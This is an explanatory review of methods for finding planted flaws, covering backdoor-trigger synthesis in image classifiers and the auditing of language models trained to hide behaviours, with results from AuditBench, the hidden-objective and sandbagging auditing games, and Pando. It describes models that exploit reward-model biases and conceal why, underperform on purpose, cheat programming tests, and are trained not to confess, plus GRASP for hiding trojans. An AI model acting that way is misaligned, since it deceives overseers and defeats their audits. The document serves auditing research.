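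The scoring probably favours occlusion because occlusion maps are solid blocks, like the mask, while gradient maps are speckled. Casper and colleagues also warn that occlusion has known difficulties with very small features, large features and sets of features.

### How the synthesis methods work

Let Fₜ(x) be the network's score for target class t when the input is x. The simplest synthesis method repeatedly moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises this score:

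x ← x + η∇Fₜ(x)

Here η is the step size. Without further restrictions, the search tends to produce an image that the network confidently classifies as a cicada but that looks like static to a person. The methods differ mainly in how they restrict the search to make the image recognisable.

Feature visualisation applies this procedure to a whole image. Casper and colleagues tried two versions. One builds the image from waves of different frequencies (a Fourier representation). The other (CPPN) draws the image with a small network and adjusts that network's weights instead of the pixels. They applied each version to both the output for the target class and units inside the ResNet-50. They chose these units by doubling the activation of each unit in the layer before the output and taking the ten that raised the target's score most.

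TABOR searches for a trigger that covers only part of a picture. It extends an earlier method, Neural Cleanse, which looks for a pattern Δ and a mask m at the same time. The mask sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel of a photograph x:

x′ = m ⊙ Δ + (1 − m) ⊙ x

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the photograph. Where it is 0.25, the new pixel is one quarter pattern and three quarters photograph. The program then minimises

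loss(F(x′), t) + α‖m‖₁

The first term is small when the network assigns the altered photograph to class t. The second adds up the values in the mask, so it is larger for larger triggers. This penalty is useful because a planted trigger is a shortcut, so a small pattern may be enough to make the network choose the trojan's target class when other classes need a larger one. TABOR adds more penalties on the trigger's size, but its developers had difficulty recovering large or complex triggers. Casper and colleagues' patches covered about 8% of the photograph.

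To make an adversarial patch, the program starts with a fixed-size patch of random pixels, pastes it onto many photographs at random positions, and adjusts it until it shifts the model's classifications towards the target class. The patch has to keep working after random distortions, and a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels reduces static.

Robust feature-level adversaries also use a patch, but they produce it with BigGAN, an image generator already trained to make realistic pictures. The method changes the generator's internal activations instead of individual pixels, so the patch tends to change by whole features, such as a texture or the shape of an object. Casper and colleagues added a variant that fine-tunes the generator's weights so that it can produce many different patches for the same target.

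They also introduced SNAFUE, which uses synthetic patches to search for real photographs with a similar effect:

1. Make ten synthetic patches with the generator.
2. Run these patches and 265,457 small natural images through the network, and record the activations in the layer before the output.
3. Select the 300 natural images with activations most like those of the synthetic patches, leaving out any for which the target class is among the network's ten best guesses.
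4. Paste each one onto 50 photographs and keep the ten that raise the target's score most.

Real photographs are easier to describe than synthetic patches, but using them makes SNAFUE dependent on a dataset again. It can't return a photograph of a fork if the dataset has none. Even when Casper and colleagues added the four patch triggers to the dataset, SNAFUE found only two of them.

### What 1,000 people recognised

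For each trojan, Casper and colleagues made 100 images with each method and kept the ten that best achieved the method's objective. They surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the images from one method, and the tenth saw images from all nine. The table shows how often people picked the right trigger from eight options, averaged over the four trojans of each type. Guessing would give 12.5%.

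| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Feature visualisation, Fourier, inner units | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Feature visualisation, Fourier, target class | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Feature visualisation, CPPN, inner units | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Feature visualisation, CPPN, target class | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
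| Robust feature-level adversaries | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| The same, with a fine-tuned generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

No method helped people recognise the triggers even 50% of the time overall, in large part because of the style trojans. With robust feature-level adversaries, people recognised the other eight triggers 65% of the time. On the style trojans they did no better than guessing, and somewhat worse with all nine tools together, so the images may have misled them.

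The best methods did better on natural features than on patches, even though the natural-feature trojans were much weaker. The network classified only 31% of images containing a fork as "cicada", yet 98% of people shown images from robust feature-level adversaries recognised a fork. A tool can reveal a trojan that the network has learned only weakly. The survey may explain part of the difference between natural features and patches, because it offered words as answers for natural features and pictures for the other types.

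Results varied widely between trojans. With the fine-tuned generator, only 1% of people recognised the fork, but 69% recognised the strawberry, compared with 10% who recognised the strawberry with the original version. If an auditor somehow knew which tool to use for each trojan, the average recognition rate would be 72%. Showing people images from all the tools gave 49%, which is not significantly better than the best single method, and it sometimes lowered recognition. For example, 97% of people recognised the smiley emoji when they saw only the CPPN images of the target class, but only 70% did when they saw images from all the tools.

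Casper and colleagues also tried replacing the people with CLIP, a model that matches images with text, but CLIP did worse and was less consistent.

### Why a real search is harder

Multiple-choice tests can make a failed method look successful. TABOR's images were essentially noise, yet it scored highest on style trojans. Casper and colleagues suspect that participants, who had to choose an answer, picked whichever option the noise happened to resemble. The questions weren't trivial, because the researchers had made the wrong options similar to the right one in colour or meaning. But an auditor without a list of options may learn nothing from a vague shape that looks more like a fork than like seven other things.

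The researchers also gave every method the trojan's target class, which is the label the trigger makes the model predict. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so an auditor who didn't know the target would have to repeat the search for each class and look through 10,000 images, at ten per class. If the trojan affects only images from one source class, there are 999,000 possible pairs of source and target to search.

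Nobody measured how often people would raise false alarms either. Synthesis methods return images for any class, so people could see a trigger in images for a class without a trojan.

### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes other researchers' attempts to beat the 49%. Entrants submitted ten images or captions for each of the 12 known trojans, and the organisers gave the same kind of survey to 100 people. They also offered a separate prize for identifying the four secret trojans by any means. All four were of the natural-feature type.

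Only the winning entry, by Yun and colleagues, beat 49%. They modified the version with the fine-tuned generator to penalise patches that looked like the target class. They also compared the trojaned network's predictions with a clean network's to see which classes the trojan had caused the network to confuse.

Moore and colleagues came second with FEUD, which first makes a rough synthetic patch and has another model describe it. A diffusion model then uses the description to redraw the patch as a clearer, more realistic image. FEUD's scores in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) average 45%. It worked very well for the clownfish, which 92% of people recognised, but only 3% recognised the apple. The captions that Moore and Shriver published with their code describe the apple trigger as a blue and green object in someone's hands, and elephant skin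 as a plate of food with a banana. A drawback of redrawing the patch is that a wrong guess can look as realistic as a right one.

TextCAVs, the third-placed entry, doesn't generate images. As Nicolson, Gal and Noble explain in *TextCAVs* (2024), it is a form of TCAV in which the user types a concept instead of collecting pictures of it. They train a linear function h to convert CLIP's representations into the activations of the network under test. For a typed word c, the concept's direction is then

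v = h(CLIP(c))

and the method measures the network's sensitivity to it as TCAV does. For the competition, a language model supplied a list of candidate words, and Nicolson ranked them by how much more sensitive the trojaned network was to each word than a clean network. The user doesn't need a picture of a fork, but somebody, or some model, has to think of the word.

Tagade and Rumbelow came fourth with Prototype Generation, a kind of feature visualisation that places very few restrictions on the image. They found that ordinary features of the target class tended to obscure the trojan. A fifth entrant, Nguyen, used SNAFUE and competed only for the secret trojans. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* gives the final ranking.

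| Entrant | Method | Place on the 12 known trojans | Secret trojans identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Fine-tuned generator | 1st, above 49% | 4 of 4 |
| Moore and colleagues | FEUD | 2nd, 45% | 3 of 4 |
| Nicolson | TextCAVs | 3rd | 4 of 4 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Prototype Generation | 4th | 3 of 4 |
| Nguyen | SNAFUE | Not entered | 1 of 4 |

The secret trojans made the network more likely to label a picture as a lawn mower if it contained a spoon, a drum if it contained a carrot, a salmon if it contained a chair, and a punching bag if it contained a potted plant. Entrants got 15 of 20 guesses right. This is stronger evidence for the tools than the survey, because the entrants had no list of possible answers. Four of the five entrants identified the chair trojan, even though it worked on only 18% of pictures. However, the entrants were specialists who knew the target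 classes and knew that each trigger was an everyday object.

Two of Nguyen's wrong guesses were boxing gloves for the punching bag and a barrel for the drum. A network with no trojan might well associate these pairs too. Comparing the network with a clean one helps rule out such candidates, and both methods that identified all four secret trojans can make this comparison. An auditor could also make it if a company had fine-tuned its model from a public one, but usually not if it had trained the model from scratch.

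### Later results

The competition page still lists Yun and colleagues' entry as the record, although the contest closed in March 2024 and the page may not include later attempts. Style triggers remain unsolved on this benchmark. FEUD averaged 12.5% on them, the score expected from guessing, and Casper and colleagues suggest these triggers may be too hard for people to interpret.

Later work has mostly used other tests. Nicolson and colleagues tried TextCAVs on a chest X-ray network with a planted bias. They removed training images of patients who had a collapsed lung but no medical device, such as a tube or pacemaker, so every remaining patient with a collapsed lung also had a device. They ranked 5,000 sentences from radiology reports by their effect on the network's score for "collapsed lung". Of the top 50 sentences, 44 were about devices, compared with 13 for a network trained on the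 full data.

A radiologist would probably notice 44 sentences about tubes even without seeing the second network's list. The method worked because the reports mention devices. Reports would be unlikely to mention a hospital tag in the corner of the image, so the engineer in the arthritis example might get no warning from this kind of list.

Security researchers often use synthesis, which they call trigger inversion, to decide whether a network has a trojan. This doesn't require anyone to recognise the trigger. Reese and colleagues describe trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach in the contests of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on trojans. Some of the methods address problems that Casper and colleagues' survey left out. K-Arm concentrates on classes that seem to be yielding a small trigger, and cuts scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with searching every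 class in full. FeatureRE looks for the trojan in the activations as well as the pixels and can detect triggers that change an image's style. Its 93% detection accuracy comes from different data and a different task, so it doesn't show that people could now name the jaguar or the wood grain.

Ex-Ray deals with false alarms by comparing the units that a reconstructed trigger affects with those that normally distinguish the two classes. If they largely overlap, it dismisses the trigger as natural. That may be right for someone looking for sabotage, but an auditor would still want to know if a common object made the network fail. An attacker can also hide a trojan from these searches with GRASP, a technique that trains the network so that its output changes more sharply around inputs with the trigger. This makes the trigger harder to find with gradients.

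Synthesis has also found flaws that nobody planted. Casper and colleagues ran SNAFUE on an ordinary ResNet-18 and found, for example, that pasting a cat onto a photocopier could make the network classify it as a printer. They knew of nine previously published cases in which pasting one natural image onto another fools an ImageNet classifier, and SNAFUE found patches that worked for all nine. It was much less effective when the two classes were unrelated. In 100 attempts to make clothing look like traffic-related objects, which might reveal how a car could miss a pedestrian, only one of 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the pictures.

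In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), researchers suspected that some birthday-cake pictures in CC3M, a public collection of captioned images, acted as a backdoor. They adapted the mask-and-pattern search to CLIP, aimed it at the caption of those pictures, and recovered a trigger with a high success rate. The same search was not effective on ordinary ImageNet classes, which makes it less likely that they had merely found a way to fool the model. But they already had the caption, so they were testing a suspected flaw rather than discovering one.

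Reese and colleagues are much less optimistic about large language models, where the number of possible inputs is enormous and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. BAIT, the method that won both of TrojAI's language-model rounds, searches for the text a trojan makes the model produce, rather than for the trigger. It tries each item in the model's vocabulary as the first word of that text and checks whether the model then continues with unusual certainty.

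## Language models trained to hide a behaviour

A trojaned language model has a particular trigger and output that a method like BAIT can search for, but many of the flaws that worry auditors have neither. A tendency to flatter users or argue against AI regulation, for example, may affect some of a model's answers and be absent from most conversations. To report it, an auditor has to recognise a pattern across many answers.

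Language models can also describe their own flaws, which could make an audit very easy. The first release of *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri and colleagues, reported that models trained on documents describing a hidden behaviour admitted it in response to about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for models trained on example conversations. An auditor can't count on such admissions, because a model may have learned to keep its behaviour secret. *AuditBench* used two kinds of training against confession, and the stricter one cut the rates to about 2% and 1%, respectively.

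The investigator may be a language model too. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) points out that expert auditors are scarce and vary in skill. Researchers can start any number of AI agents from the same state, give some of them a tool, and compare the results. But agents sometimes fail in ways that people wouldn't, such as losing track during a long investigation, so a tool that helps an agent may do little for a human auditor.

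### Four tools that use the activations

A language model passes each token of a text through a stack of layers. After layer l, the token has a vector of activations hₗ, usually several thousand numbers long. After the last layer, the model multiplies this vector by a matrix U to score every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

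The logit lens applies this last step early. Apart from a rescaling, it calculates

p = softmax(U hₗ)

for a layer partway up. If a model is avoiding the word "tree", the word may rank high at that layer even though the model goes on to print something else. The result is only a list of tokens, which is a poor way to express a disposition such as "praises researchers from one particular company".

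A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates the vector as a sum of features:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction the SAE learned, and each a measures how active the corresponding feature is on this token. Training favours accurate sums in which nearly all the a's are zero, so a person has only a few active features to read. Researchers, or a language model they use, label each feature from texts that strongly activate it. The labels can be wrong, and the SAE may have no feature for a concept that was rare in its own training data.

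Steering vectors change the activations. To make one for honesty, researchers run two transcripts that differ only in whether the final answer is honest or deceptive, and subtract the activations at the last token:

v = h(honest) − h(deceptive)

They then add c·v, where c sets the strength, to the model's activations while it answers a new question. They hope this will make its answers more candid. If c is too large, the answers become incoherent.

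An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tune a copy of the original model for this job. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and near the bottom of the stack they add an activation vector v from the model under investigation to the placeholder's own vector h:

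h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The bars stand for a vector's length. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, v shrinks to length 10 before the addition, so the oracle can handle vectors from different sources. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples, including questions about the instructions given to a model, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that involved guessing the words before or after a passage.

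In the main example, a model had learned to play Taboo, giving hints about the word "tree" without ever saying it. When asked about the model's activations at the point where its answer begins, the oracle identified both the game and the word, although it had never been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. Across 20 such models, however, the oracle named the secret word only 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box tool. On models that secretly follow coded instructions, the scores were much closer, at 59% and 52%.

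*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists invented details and vague answers among the faults of current oracles. It also warns that an oracle may just reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, which an auditor could do by reading the text herself. Such reconstruction can't explain the Taboo result, because the secret word did not appear in the text.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

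In 2025 at Anthropic, Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game with human players. Its planted flaw concerns how developers train chatbots. People rate a model's answers, a second network called a reward model learns to imitate the ratings, and the developer trains the chatbot to score well with the reward model. If the reward model has a blind spot, the chatbot can learn to exploit it.

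*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Marks and colleagues planted the flaw in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They first trained it on text that included documents about an invented Oxford study. According to these documents, all reward models share 52 biases, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. They then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal why. Its behaviour on the other five could show whether it had learned the general aim of pleasing reward models or just 47 separate habits.

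Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that earlier successes on this model relied crucially on access to its training data, where investigators could find the documents about the study. Marks and colleagues also got the model to leak information by departing from the usual chat format. It mentioned reward-model biases in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's next message, and in 11.4% when it continued a passage describing the assistant in the third person.

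Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report these figures in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights. After they trained it not to confess, both methods almost completely failed. They then looked at the 20 SAE features most active at the start of the model's answers. One was active on the documents about the Oxford study and wherever the model exploited a bias, for example by adding needless decimal places or recommending films.

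This find is suggestive because the SAE came from the ordinary Llama model and was never trained on those documents. However, in the original model the feature responds mainly to technical text, including chemistry terms. The researchers recognised its significance because they knew what they had planted. They ran no game with the replica and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team.

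### Agents investigate the same model

Anthropic later gave the original game to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data, and use interpretability tools. The agent solved the game in 13% of runs. It often fixated on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. They considered both the interpretability tools and the data search key to winning. They had used this game while developing the agent, so its score on a new model might be lower.

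The SAE's contribution is less clear than it first seemed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that these agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the documents about the Oxford study, but failed with one trained without those documents. The SAE may have been largely a complicated way to search the training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with an SAE trained only on general text, which didn't reliably help the agents. They found features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of a reward-model bias. Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences, did help agents that had no training data to search.

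The agents that could search only the first-stage training data did better than those that could search all of it. The agents seemed to assume that a flaw like this must come from the later stages of training, so when they had the later data, they mostly searched there. With only the first-stage data, they often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately.

### Models that underperform on purpose

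Every team in the Marks game knew that its model had a hidden objective. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes a harder test, in which one team prepared five models and another had to work out which of them deliberately did badly on tests of ability. Two of the models did this. The other three did not, but two of them had harmless habits intended to arouse suspicion. For comparison, the investigators had a weaker model that they knew was not underperforming on purpose.

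They spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes to look for signs of deception. They classified one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three sound models, and the only model they declared fit for release was one of the two underperforming ones. One of the sound models was their own comparison model with extra layers that did nothing. They had expected it to be more capable, so its ordinary mistakes looked deliberate.

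Relying on the probes would have led to somewhat better judgements. They gave clearly raised scores on the underperforming model that the investigators cleared. But harmless habits of phrasing also set them off, and the investigators mostly disregarded the probes because they could not reliably tell these false alarms from real ones. SAEs, which the researchers tried only after the game, turned up some suspicious features, but it is unclear whether the team could have used them without raising more false alarms. In its summary, the AI Security Institute calls both tools useful but potentially fragile and easily confused.

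In a second phase, the investigators had 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration exposed the model they had missed and helped clear one of the sound ones. By then they had lost confidence in their one correct accusation. They ran out of time to train that model on the task where it underperformed. They finished with two of the five models classified correctly and two sound models still under suspicion.

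Five models and one team are too few to give a reliable rate of false alarms. The scoring rules also encouraged the investigators to overstate their confidence, and their opponents had designed most of the sound models to look suspicious. In a practice game with simpler models, the same investigators raised no false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an AI agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it, and flagged neither of two benign models.

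Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, also use training as a test. They train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but let only a small share of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour in some contexts should need less training to show it everywhere. They score the result as

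R = (behaviour after training a share p of the weights) / (behaviour after training all of them)

Kane and colleagues tried this method on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a public model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With p at 5%, R was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0.00 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs. A large automated search had failed to provoke either of these. The auditor doesn't need the prompt that triggers a behaviour, but must suspect the behaviour and supply examples of it. Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

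### The 56 models of AuditBench

All these games use only a handful of models, so a tool's success might depend on one peculiar flaw. *AuditBench* was built to reduce that risk. Some of its 14 behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular contexts. For example, one model praises the work of Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally, and another invents citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety.

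Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways. They trained one version on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other on 40,000 documents they wrote about fictional tests in which a model called PRISM-4 showed the behaviour, and later told this version that it was PRISM-4.

Next, they had an automated system try to extract confessions and used the results to train each model in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates transcripts from which another model has removed the confession. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. With two ways of planting a behaviour and two ways of training against confession, there are four models for each of the 14 behaviours, or 56 in total.

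In about 11% of the first KTO models' training pairs, the text to imitate was, by mistake, a user's message, so the models sometimes finished an answer and then wrote the user's reply. This happened in 20.3% of the investigation transcripts that the researchers sampled, almost all of them from KTO models. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

Sheshadri and colleagues also made a second set of models based on Qwen3 14B. Kane and colleagues chose seven of these that clearly showed the planted behaviour, and their method distinguished all seven from the original Qwen. The results below come from the Llama models, all of which showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

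### What each tool added

In each of the 13 conditions, the agent could chat with the model, set its instructions, and use at most one additional tool. Each condition had 16 runs per model. Three of the tools that need no internal access change the format of the conversation. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer. With user sampling, the model writes a message as if it were the user. With text completion, the model continues a passage outside the chat format.

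The researchers also built "scaffolded" versions of these three, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once, runs them and returns the answers. Another tool gives the agent summaries of conversations held by Petri, an automated auditing program.

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
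| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Using only chat, the agent could find behaviours that appear in ordinary answers, such as flattery. Chat was also enough in 60 of 64 runs on the model that withholds information to protect animals. Scaffolding made the largest difference on models trained on documents. With scaffolded text completion, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs on these models when they had supervised training against confession, and in 82.6% when they were trained with KTO. The gains were much smaller on models trained on conversations and largely disappeared if those models were trained with KTO.

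The effect of white-box tools depended even more on how the models were trained. Success averaged 46.9% across the five white-box tools, compared with 40.2% for chat alone, on the easiest group, models trained on documents with supervised training against confession. On models trained on conversations with the same protection, success stayed at about 34%. On KTO models, the white-box tools lowered success by 3.5 percentage points for those trained on documents and 3.8 for those trained on conversations.

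Honesty steering pulls these averages down. On the easiest group it was 11 points worse than chat, so the other four tools averaged about 51%. Its overall score implies that it was about 14 points worse than chat across the other three groups. Without honesty steering, the white-box tools were probably only a point or two below chat on the KTO models. They still didn't help there, but they did less harm than the averages suggest.

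Of the other four tools, activation oracles and steering with a vector derived from confessions were the strongest, while the SAE and the logit lens added little on any group. On KTO models trained on conversations, none of the 12 tools beat chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine did worse than chat.

The comparison also favours the scaffolded tools because the agent can give them a hint about what to explore and receive fresh answers. The SAE, the logit lens and the oracle each return a fixed report on the same 50 general prompts, so the agent can't use them to examine a conversation in which the model has just done something odd. A behaviour that appears only when a user mentions Anthropic may leave little trace in the activations on those prompts, and no white-box tool helped the agent find it. Scaffolded user sampling did, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked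 at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the one trained on conversations, both of which had supervised training against confession.

The SAE's best case was a model that criticises specific laws on AI. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs. The SAE report listed features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. The agent then asked the model about AI policy until the bias became clear, and succeeded in eight of 16 runs. A rise this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the researchers picked this case from hundreds of combinations of model and tool. The model was also one of 12 on which they had adjusted their tools, including the filter that selects which SAE features the agent sees. On the same model, the agent succeeded in 14 runs with the oracle,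 15 with scaffolded prefilling and 15 with text completion.

### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues first tested the tools without the agent. In one test, a language model read a tool's output and guessed the hidden behaviour. In another, a language model that already knew the behaviour judged whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. Some tools did well on these tests but didn't help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

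One is that agents underuse a good tool or use it badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. The scaffolded version reliably exposed the behaviours of some models trained on documents, but on those same models the agent with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs. When the agent had prefilling, it often started the model's answer with words the model would probably have used anyway. The scaffolded versions largely avoid this problem because the helper model writes the prompts.

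Noisy tools can also draw an agent away from a method that was working. Models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone. Half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself, which were unrelated to most of the planted behaviours. The summaries did help the agent detect deference to users who are wrong, which it found in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it found the animal-welfare behaviour in only 37 runs, down from 60.

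The third reason is that an agent may see the right evidence and still not form the right hypothesis. When the model that cheats on programming tests can't solve a problem, it writes code that merely returns the answers the tests expect. The SAE's features about competitive programming were a good lead, and a person who knows about this behaviour can see at once why they matter, but the agent didn't make the connection. Agents can also misread black-box evidence. For a model that becomes more and more excitable during a conversation, the Petri summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but agents mistook it for flattery.

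Some of the gap therefore comes from how the researchers measured the tools. A judge who knows the planted behaviour only has to recognise evidence for it, whereas the agent has to think of the behaviour first. The heat map tests had the same weakness when the person scoring the map already knew about the hospital tag. The agent's limits matter too, since Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that scaffolding may make less difference as agents become more capable, but they didn't test whether a stronger agent would get more out of the SAE or the logit lens.

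## What internal access adds to questioning the model

The best tools in *AuditBench* gave the agent more answers from the model, and more varied ones, without needing access to its activations. This makes a white-box tool's success harder to interpret. Suppose an agent uses a steering vector to make a model more candid, and the model's answers then reveal the flaw. A better prompt might have revealed it too. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder.

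Models differ considerably in how much they reveal about themselves. Among the medical models that Wang and colleagues trained, the more often a model mentioned its own bias, the better an AI agent was at finding it through black-box questioning (correlation 0.79). *Pando* includes models that explain themselves truthfully, falsely or not at all, to separate the value of a tool from the value of good questions.

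### A limit on what a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues also worked out the most that a tool could improve a perfect reasoner's predictions. Let D be the example inputs with the model's answers, V the model's own explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input, and Y the model's answer to it. Acc* is the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach with the information in brackets and the new input. Then

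0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has the examples, the explanation and the new input. The gain can't be negative, because a predictor can ignore the tool. The upper limit holds because the best predictor always picks the more likely answer, so the tool can help only by changing the estimated probability of "yes". Pinsker's inequality bounds the average size of that change in terms of I.

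Suppose the examples leave yes and no equally likely, and the tool's output moves the probability of yes to 60% in half of the cases and 40% in the rest. Accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. The output carries about 0.02 nats of information (units based on natural logarithms), for which the formula allows a gain of 10.03 points, very close to the actual 10. Now suppose the examples already make yes 90% likely, and the tool moves this to 80% or 100%. The tool still adds information, and the formula allows a gain of 19 points, but accuracy stays at 90% because the best guess is yes either way.

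### 720 models with hidden rules

Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to follow hidden rules when deciding whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a policy. Each rule is a decision tree that uses up to four of the ten facts in the input. The researchers trained the rules into the weights because a tool could have read them directly from a prompt. To get an explanation, they started the model's answer with "yes, because" or "no, because" and let it write ten more tokens. The models with false explanations named facts that their real rule never used.

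One of the models that answered yes or no about cars used only fuel economy. In the ten examples, it answered yes for the cars that got 25, 27, 29 and 30 miles per gallon and no for the six that got between 35 and 59. Answering yes for cars from 2009 or earlier would fit only eight of the ten. Given the examples and a tool's output, GPT-5.1 wrote that the answer is yes for cars that get 32 miles per gallon or less. GPT-4.1 applied this rule to the other 90 cars and matched the model on 97% of them. The examples fit any threshold between 30 and 35, so some of the errors probably came from cars in that range. A careful reader could have found this rule from the examples alone, without the tool.

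A second car model used colour, horsepower and drivetrain. The tool ranked these three facts above the other seven, scoring drivetrain 14.2, horsepower 12.4 and colour 7.7. But GPT-5.1, which had instructions to start with a simple rule, wrote that the answer is yes for white cars with front-wheel drive. It left out horsepower, which the tool had ranked second, and got 75% of the remaining cars right.

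### Relevance patching

The scores in both examples came from relevance patching, or RelP (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), a shortcut for a slower method called activation patching. Activation patching tests one component of a network at a time. The researcher runs the model on an input x, replaces that component's activation with the one from a different input x′, and records how much the output changes. This measures the component's effect directly, but it takes a separate run for every component.

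Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients. If n(x) is a component's activation and L is a measure of the output, such as the gap between the scores for two answers, the estimated effect is

(n(x′) − n(x)) · ∂L/∂n

If the activation would change from 2 to 5 and the gradient is 0.1, the estimate is 0.3. In a deep network, the gradient can be a poor guide to such a large change. RelP replaces it with a coefficient ρ from layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that exposed the horse tag in 2019:

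(n(x′) − n(x)) · ρ

The rules for calculating ρ treat some parts of the network, such as the attention weights, as constants, which makes the result less noisy. RelP needs two forward runs and one backward run, the same as attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching on sentences in which one person gives an object to another. For one type of component in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for attribution patching's estimates and 0.956 for RelP's.

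Zhong and colleagues use RelP's backward pass to score each input token by its effect on the gap between "yes" and "no", then add up the token scores within each fact. The result is a feature attribution, much like a heat map over a sentence.

### What each tool added in *Pando*

The table shows the percentage of new answers that the agent predicted correctly, averaged over rules of all four sizes.

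| Added to the ten examples | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Asking the model why | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the models to explain themselves worked better than any white-box tool when they answered truthfully. When they lied, asking was slightly worse than using the examples alone, and the agent more often named irrelevant facts from the false explanation. RelP helped in all three settings, by 3.7 to 6.4 points. The SAE, the logit lens and circuit tracing (which follows influence through a network's features from the input to the answer) never beat the examples alone by more than half a point.

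RelP's gain looks less impressive beside a script that used no tool. The script generated 200,000 candidate decision trees, discarded those that didn't fit the ten examples, and took a vote among the rest. It scored 78.5% on the models with false explanations, almost the same as RelP's 78.7%, and was about three points behind RelP in the other two settings. The script relied on the fact that the rules were trees, which an auditor wouldn't know. Still, some of RelP's gain may have come from making up for the language model's weak use of the examples.

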